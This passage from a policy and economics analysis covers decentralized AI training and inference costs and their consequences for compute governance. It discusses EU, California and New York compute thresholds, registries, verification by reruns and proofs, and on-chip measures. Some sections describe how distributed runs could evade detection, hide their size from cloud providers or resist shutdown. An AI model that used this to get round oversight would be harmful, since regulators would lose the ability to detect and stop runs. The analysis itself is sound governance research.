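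Pluralis-8B was an achievement for training over home connections, but its many machines supplied little computing power. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, contributed over 40 days, joining and leaving as they liked. Together they averaged about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same as 25 busy data center GPUs at 3 × 10¹⁴ each.

The largest known data center grew from the capacity of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips to that of 1.5 million in roughly a year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about speed, it has about 1,000 times the capacity of Covenant-72B's network at the end of 2025.

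To estimate how large a network could get, Epoch AI looks at two precedents. One is Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, which peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2020. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. This estimate is generous because it treats a peak as a sustained speed. Gensyn's *GPT@home* notes that even frontier companies struggle to reach 40% of their chips' peak. At a third of peak and with an overhead multiple of 2.9, the run would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of plain training, less than Reflection AI used for Beam. The largest data center of 2026 has about 600 times Folding@home's record speed.

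Bitcoin is the more hopeful precedent, because its miners get paid. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, enough for a gigawatt AI site and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $30 billion now covers only about eleven days. Payments for decentralized AI training are also much smaller. All the tokens of Bittensor, the blockchain that paid Covenant-72B's participants, were worth $2.7 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that token prices and the cost of B200 GPUs left participants little room to optimize.

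Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and run 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that the current growth could last 3 to 6 years. At 20-fold growth a year, though, they would reach those compute limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years, well before catching up. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

Idle chips could also supply a lot of computing power. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, the total is now around 40 million, and even one percent of that would exceed the largest data center of 2025. But owners of good chips have had no trouble finding customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40% in 2026 as demand jumped. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental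 Price Index* found in November that 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Listings are a poor measure of idle stock, but they suggest that spare capacity is mostly consumer hardware.

### What the builders say

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), by the founder of Pluralis, makes the most ambitious argument that the multiple doesn't matter. Long wrote that the price of training is not the central metric, since a network might assemble far more computing power than any company, train the best model, and recover the higher cost because everyone would use it. His evidence was that Bitcoin miners drew 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own. The largest AI data centers are now close to a gigawatt each, so the gap between Bitcoin mining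 and even a single AI site is already much smaller.

Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, added that volunteers alone would never reach the necessary scale and that contributors have to profit. This is more realistic, but it makes price matter again, since contributors will compare what the network pays with what they could earn by renting out the same GPU. He also recalled a senior engineer at a frontier company saying that splitting a model over the internet would break "training physics". Pluralis-8B is a counterexample to that objection, but it doesn't resolve the one about scale.

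Other builders have moved in different directions. After its 40-billion-parameter run, Nous Research announced a shift "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, with several models training in parallel. Prime Intellect went furthest back toward the data center. According to Sacra, it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200 GPUs and now runs a marketplace for rented GPUs and a managed training service.

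The part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B turned to a contest that avoids slow links. As Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains, each participant trained the current best model alone, on any hardware and data, and a clear improvement became the next starting point. Participants didn't have to synchronize, so L / u should be close to 1. But only 203 of 2,163 attempts to beat the best model succeeded. If each took the same amount of work, R was about 10.7, and the contest needed far more compute than Covenant-72B's method would have for the same progress. The resulting 8.6-billion-parameter model scored 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B. Its makers haven't named the training data or reported whether they checked it for test questions, so the higher score is weak evidence that the model is better.

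### The discount that breaks even

Builders of these networks usually reply that their hardware is cheaper. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* complains that they typically don't publish total costs, and asks for comparisons in dollars from start to finish. In the meantime, the multiple gives the discount they need:

break-even discount = 1 − 1 / multiple

A multiple of 1.6 requires hardware that is 39% cheaper for the same speed, 2.9 requires 66%, and 1,900 requires 99.95%.

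The table compares this with rental prices, mostly Sarı's medians for November 2026. The plain run uses reserved H100s. Peak speeds are Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic. The last column gives the largest multiple at which a run on each kind of hardware costs no more than the plain run.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Peak, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Price per hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
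| H100, reserved | $3.26 | 0.99 | $3.30 | 1 |
| H100, interruptible (46% off the on-demand price) | $2.11 | 0.99 | $2.13 | 1.5 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.48 | 0.165 | $2.91 | 1.1 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.72 | 0.21 | $3.43 | 0.96 |
| A100 at Orion-100B's price | $1.25 | 0.312 | $4.01 | 0.8 |
| RTX 4090, electricity only | $0.07 | 0.165 | $0.41 | 8 |

No rental price is nearly low enough to offset a multiple of 2.9. Interruptible H100s are almost cheap enough to offset a multiple of 1.6, the figure with no learning penalty, but a company with fault-tolerant software could rent them too. Older chips cost less per hour but more per unit of work.

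Only the last row has a price low enough to offset the overhead. It assumes an owner whose card would otherwise sit idle and who charges only for electricity, at 450 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the network has to split the model by layers. Gensyn cites an early experiment of that kind that ran 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than a data center. With the same filtering and checking as before, and no learning penalty, the multiple is 2.6 to 5.4, which this owner's price would cover. Idle hardware could therefore compete in principle, but it would be hard to find enough owners willing to run their cards for almost nothing.

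Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, claims that distributed training is already economically compelling. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that 48 A100s in five data centers trained at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. They also spent 18% of the time synchronizing. Together this gives

0.65 × 0.82 ≈ 0.53

or a multiple of 1.9, before any learning penalty or checking. Breaking even takes a 47% discount, and $1.25 is 36% below the median A100 price of $1.94. Cruz expects that ten times as many inner steps would cut the synchronizing to about 2% of the time. The multiple would then be 1.6 and the discount almost exactly enough, if the longer rounds did no harm to learning. A run of 1.1 billion tokens can't show whether they would.

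However, that comparison is with A100s in a data center, and a company starting a run today would use newer chips. Cruz also points out that one Orion replica costs $20 per hour, while one Covenant-72B peer costs $50. The lower hourly price makes it cheaper to take part, but the peer's eight B200s have about 3.6 times the peak speed of the replica's sixteen A100s for 2.5 times the price, so each operation costs less on the peer.

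### Break-even for inference

Decentralized networks have a much better chance of competing in inference, because the cost multiple can be close to 1 and a modest discount is enough. How large the discount must be depends on how soon the user needs the answer and how much proof they want.

| Use | What matters | Method | Multiple | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, model fits at one site | speed | fingerprints, 5% of answers checked | 1.03 | 3% |
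| Attempts for reinforcement learning | volume | the same | 1.03 | 3% |
| Confidential documents | secrecy | trusted hardware | 1.15 | 13% |
| Large document collections, model split across sites | volume | fingerprints, 5% checked | 1.9 | 47% |
| Payments that can settle a week later | a right to object | one full rerun of each answer | 2 | 50% |
| Evidence for a court or regulator | proof | zero-knowledge proof | about 47 | 98% |

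Consumer cards can offer the first few of these discounts. When a machine serves only a few users at a time, its memory speed limits how fast it runs. An RTX 4090 reads about 1 terabyte per second for $0.48 an hour, while a reserved H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second for $3.26 an hour, so the consumer card is about 51% cheaper for the same memory speed. With large batches, computing speed is the limit instead, and the discount shrinks to 12%. Both discounts exceed 3%, provided the model fits on the card and the network can keep it busy.

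Reinforcement learning may be the best use of decentralized computing. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* says that generating attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time. The company generates them on Macs and updates the weights on a data center GPU.

Moving data can also decide the matter. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) gives a simple test for whether to compute where the data already are:

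bytes moved × price per byte > extra cost of computing locally

Suppose a hospital wants to process a terabyte of scans, and the job costs $200 in a distant data center or $280 on its own machines. Sending the scans to the data center costs another $90 at 9 cents per gigabyte, so the hospital saves $10 by processing them locally. A chatbot would save almost nothing on data transfer by running locally, because a text prompt is only a few kilobytes. *DICOMPUTE* adds that keeping data in one place can have value that market prices don't reflect.

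For the last row of the table, the cost per answer matters, not the discount. At Attestable's claimed speed, proving a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer takes about 28 seconds on an H100, which costs 3 cents at the on-demand price. Producing the answer on a busy H100 costs less than a tenth of a cent. A bank that has to defend a loan decision would hardly notice the 3 cents. A chatbot company with a billion answers a day would pay about $31 million a day for proofs that few of its users would check.

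## What the costs mean for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments find this attractive. Large training runs are easy to detect because they use a lot of equipment and electricity. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, which come from very few factories. Operations can also be counted, and their number is a rough guide to what a model can do.

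Decentralized training complicates compute governance. Its overhead means the same number of operations produces a weaker model than centralized training would, and spreading a run over many sites and owners makes it harder to detect the run or hold anyone responsible for it.

### What a FLOP threshold measures

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider needs a copyright policy, a public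 summary of the training data and, usually, technical documentation. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The legal count differs from the overhead multiple. The EU guidelines include computation that contributes to a model's capabilities and leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations. In terms of the accounting formula:

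- The learning penalty L counts in full, because the extra training steps change the weights.
- Time lost to slow links doesn't count, because a waiting machine performs no operations.
- Reruns and proofs probably don't count, since they don't improve the model.
- Rejected updates are a gray area. They never reach the model, which suggests leaving them out. But a developer that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 must count the work for all 100.

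Suppose that an open network with the L of 1.79 assumed in the previous section trains a model with exactly 10²⁵ counted FLOP. A plain run would need only

10²⁵ / 1.79 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

for an equally good model, and would stay well below the threshold. If rejected updates count as well, the equivalent plain run is about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is therefore stricter for a decentralized run than for a data center, if the aim is to regulate capable models.

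The network can't avoid this by counting each participant separately. Under the EU guidelines, the training compute of a model made by averaging the weights of other models includes the compute used to train all of those models. California likewise adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they raise the quality of a model trained with a given number of FLOP. Ansari treats this as the best-documented threat to compute thresholds. A network can use most of these improvements, so it could eventually train a model that stays below the threshold but matches today's models above it.

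Decentralized runs have so far been too small to trigger the heavier duties. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times the EU's lower threshold but about 1/21 of its systemic-risk threshold and 1/208 of California's. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would leave decentralized networks even further below it.

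### Who answers for a network without an owner?

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the EU guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator, though sometimes it is the consortium itself. Covenant AI would therefore be the obvious candidate for provider of Covenant-72B. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and the uploader, not the repository's host, remains responsible.

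A coordinator must summarize the training data, but even a willing one could have trouble doing so. Gauntlet lets peers train on more data than the network assigns them, so the coordinator may not know all the data used. An open-source license doesn't remove the duty to summarize, though it does remove some documentation duties, only for models without systemic risk.

The guidelines give no example of a network without a coordinator. Under them, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider. A regulator might try to extend this reasoning to an ownerless model, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

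California's wording fits a network less well. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and has used or intends to use the required computing power. If 20 peers shared a run of just over 10²⁶ operations equally, each would have used about 5 × 10²⁴. The organizer would have initiated the training, but it is unclear whether the organizer "used" the computing power of other people's machines.

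The revenue test narrows the law further. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The total includes affiliates, but only those under common control, which strangers on a network are not. The market value of a network's tokens isn't revenue either. A network that qualified as a frontier developer would probably have only the lighter duties:

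- to publish a short report when it releases a model
- to report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- to make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California's legislature acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

New York has moved toward the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments effective on January 1, 2027 align the state's RAISE Act with California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the original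 act identified large developers by compute, while the amendments use revenue instead. A compute test could have covered a network with many machines and no income, if someone counted as its developer.

### What regulators can see

Kryś and colleagues name four risks from training over slow links:

- **Proliferation:** more groups can build capable models by pooling their chips.
- **Loss of shutdownability:** a network without a central point offers nowhere to stop a run or a deployed model.
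- **Compute structuring:** a developer can divide a run so that no single cloud provider sees its full size.
- **Loss of detectability:** regulators can no longer rely on finding one very large cluster.

Which of these risks apply depends on the run. A permissionless network is easy to find because it has to tell strangers how to join. A regulator could join too, which would have cost about $50 an hour at Covenant-72B's prices, but stopping the network would be difficult. A company that spreads a run over its own sites doesn't need to announce it, but if the run is found, a court can reach the company's managers and assets.

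The open runs so far also relied on central components, such as Cloudflare's storage for Covenant-72B and the trusted trainer for INTELLECT-2, so they could probably have been stopped, or at least interrupted, without visiting every participant.

Inference may be harder to control than training because it loses much less efficiency when it moves to strangers' machines. For a model that fits at one site, the overhead multiple is about 1.03, which is too low to discourage anyone. Kryś and colleagues note that governments still have a place to intervene, since running an openly released model at scale takes specialized hardware, usually in large clusters.

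Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centers, decentralized training limits which models a regulation can reach. How much this matters depends on the regulation's compute threshold. The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated earlier for 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of California's threshold.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider the fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data center compute to train a frontier model, even by combining several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that secret sites would need conspicuous fiber construction. Covenant-72B weakens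 the point about fiber, since it was trained over ordinary internet connections, but it doesn't affect the argument about ownership, because training over slow links takes more chips.

The same article warns that reinforcement learning could change this because it needs less communication between machines. INTELLECT-2 supports the point, since inference workers supplied about four-fifths of its compute.

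Rahman estimates that distributed training costs about three times as much as centralized training and finds that rules relying on large sites alone leave a gap. Most companies have no reason to pay that much more, so the gap currently matters mainly for governments planning much stricter rules. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve in the meantime, but they take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall.

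### Remedies that don't depend on large sites

Rahman recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programs and inspections. A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. Overhead makes a registry more effective, because a run with an overhead multiple of 3 needs three times as many chips or takes three times as long. Gaming cards might fall outside the registry, but even hundreds of them supply little computing power, as Pluralis-8B showed.

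A registry shows who owns a chip but not necessarily where it is. Ansari describes a check that measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, far less than a large training run.

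Cloud companies could also verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks verify the identity of theirs. Each company can do this for its own customers, but seeing a customer's total use requires companies to share information. Kryś and colleagues said in 2025 that work on such schemes was progressing too slowly.

Whistleblower programs suit companies better than volunteer networks because a volunteer has no employer to report, though every participant in an open training run can see at least part of it. California's law provides for reports from employees. The final New York act omits whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

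Physical inspection requires no new technology, but it is labor-intensive, and an inspector sees only what is happening on the day of the visit. A government could regularly inspect a few dozen data centers, but it could hardly inspect hundreds of homes as often, and it would learn little from those visits.

Duties that apply at release hold wherever the model was trained. In California, a frontier developer must publish its report before or when it makes a model available to others. This is late for an open network, because peers with full replicas already have copies of the model. The EU's notification duty can apply before training begins, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. An open network may struggle to predict whether it will cross that threshold, because fewer peers may join than planned, as happened with Covenant-72B.

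### Confirming a declared run

Current compute rules rely on developers to report their own figures. The EU guidelines accept any reasonable method of estimating compute if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

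Some of the checks that let strangers train a model together could also serve a regulator or a treaty partner. Loss scores like Gauntlet's would be of little use because they don't show how a participant produced an update. Reruns and proofs can show more. The table applies the earlier estimates to a plain run that costs $100 million.

| Check | Addition to the bill | What the checker learns | What it can confirm |
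|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | almost nothing | a FLOP total | nothing independently |
| Rerun of 5% of steps | $5 million, plus recording | weights, data and program | that the sampled steps followed the declared program |
| Rerun in trusted hardware | $11–36 million for recording, plus the checks | mainly whether the steps pass | the same, if the hardware is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled operations | $2–10 million, plus about $0.3 million for proofs | fingerprints and the model's rough size | that the sampled operations match the committed record |
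| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | about $100 billion | fingerprints and the model's rough size | the whole declared computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the final loss | almost nothing | the loss on the auditor's texts | how well the model predicts those texts |

The trusted-hardware figure comes from fine-tuning tests on two models and may not apply to pretraining. The $2–10 million figure is for a design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues that has not yet been built.

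A regulator looking only for large falsehoods could spend much less by rerunning a random sample of training steps. If the $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000. Checking 50 random steps would cost about $50,000 and almost always expose a developer who faked a tenth of the work. Detecting a hidden backdoor requires a different kind of test.

None of these checks can find a run that nobody declared. They can confirm what a developer says about one set of machines, but other machines may have been training something else. An agreement that limits total compute therefore also needs a record of where the chips are, which only registries and inspections can supply.

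### Who pays, and whose secrets are at stake

A company could afford a sampled check, since $10 million is about 2% of annual revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold. Regulators could also spread the cost. MultiState reports that large developers in New York will pay assessments to fund oversight, and such assessments could in principle pay for reruns too.

In an open network, the money would have to come from the participants' rewards or from the public. The amounts are smaller. At $6.25 per GPU-hour, rerunning 5% of Covenant-72B's accepted work would have cost about $92,000. If the network publishes its weights, program and data, it has few secrets to protect, and the checker can rerun the steps. A group of hospitals training on patient records would need more privacy, as would Pluralis, whose business plan depends on nobody obtaining a complete copy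 of the model.

Secrecy matters most between rival companies or states. An ordinary rerun gives the auditor everything it needs to copy the model. Under the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor learns only the number of layers and the model's approximate size, which developers often have to disclose to regulators anyway. States may also hesitate to rely on trusted hardware, because it is designed by a few companies that a rival government may influence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators, and a prototype of their own system about three.

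Some argue that verification technology has to exist before treaty negotiations begin. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons come with inspections, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without verification. An AI treaty would be in the same position if it depended on proofs that cost a hundred billion dollars to produce, so it would have to rely on sampling instead.

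### Measures built into hardware

Ansari reviews 20 measures and rates how close each is to practical use. Some examples:

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | customer identity checks, chip registries, software-based location checks |
| Needs research | operation counters on chips, proofs of training, trusted hardware for training, remote off-switches |
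| Speculative | requiring several parties' digital signatures before a run can start |

The measures that are usable now mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would depend more on measures that still need research. Even the mature measures have not been fully tested. Software has identified AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an uncooperative operator. Ansari also found no published false alarm rate for power monitoring.

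The paper doesn't assess what the measures would cost, but some of its figures allow a rough estimate for the chips themselves. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with about 40,000 transistors per block. On an Nvidia H100, they would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks. The estimate also leaves out design, testing and any loss of speed. For a design that routes all of a chip's traffic through a separate security processor, nobody has published the effect on performance.

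Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If development starts in 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The measures depend on a few manufacturers agreeing to build them in, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates and the readiness ratings are one researcher's judgment.

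Compute governance also raises objections about privacy and power. Monitoring exposes what customers do with their machines, and stronger privacy protections usually weaken verification. A remote off-switch would let the countries that control chip production shut down everyone else's computing, which many governments would reject. Established companies could use licensing to keep out competitors, and an authoritarian government could use a chip registry against its opponents. Ansari suggests requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, but no one has worked out such a system in detail.

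Milton Mueller makes the most skeptical argument in Ansari's review. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. The overhead figures weaken this argument for frontier models. Training one still takes so many specialized chips that a government can regulate it without controlling every computer, and distributing the work increases the number of chips needed. But the argument becomes stronger as the compute threshold for regulation falls, because more networks of ordinary machines can then reach it.

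Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature technology but not to pass rules that assume it already works. In the meantime, Ansari recommends that they agree on common standards for chip registries and customer identity checks, both of which would be useful even if on-chip counters never become available.
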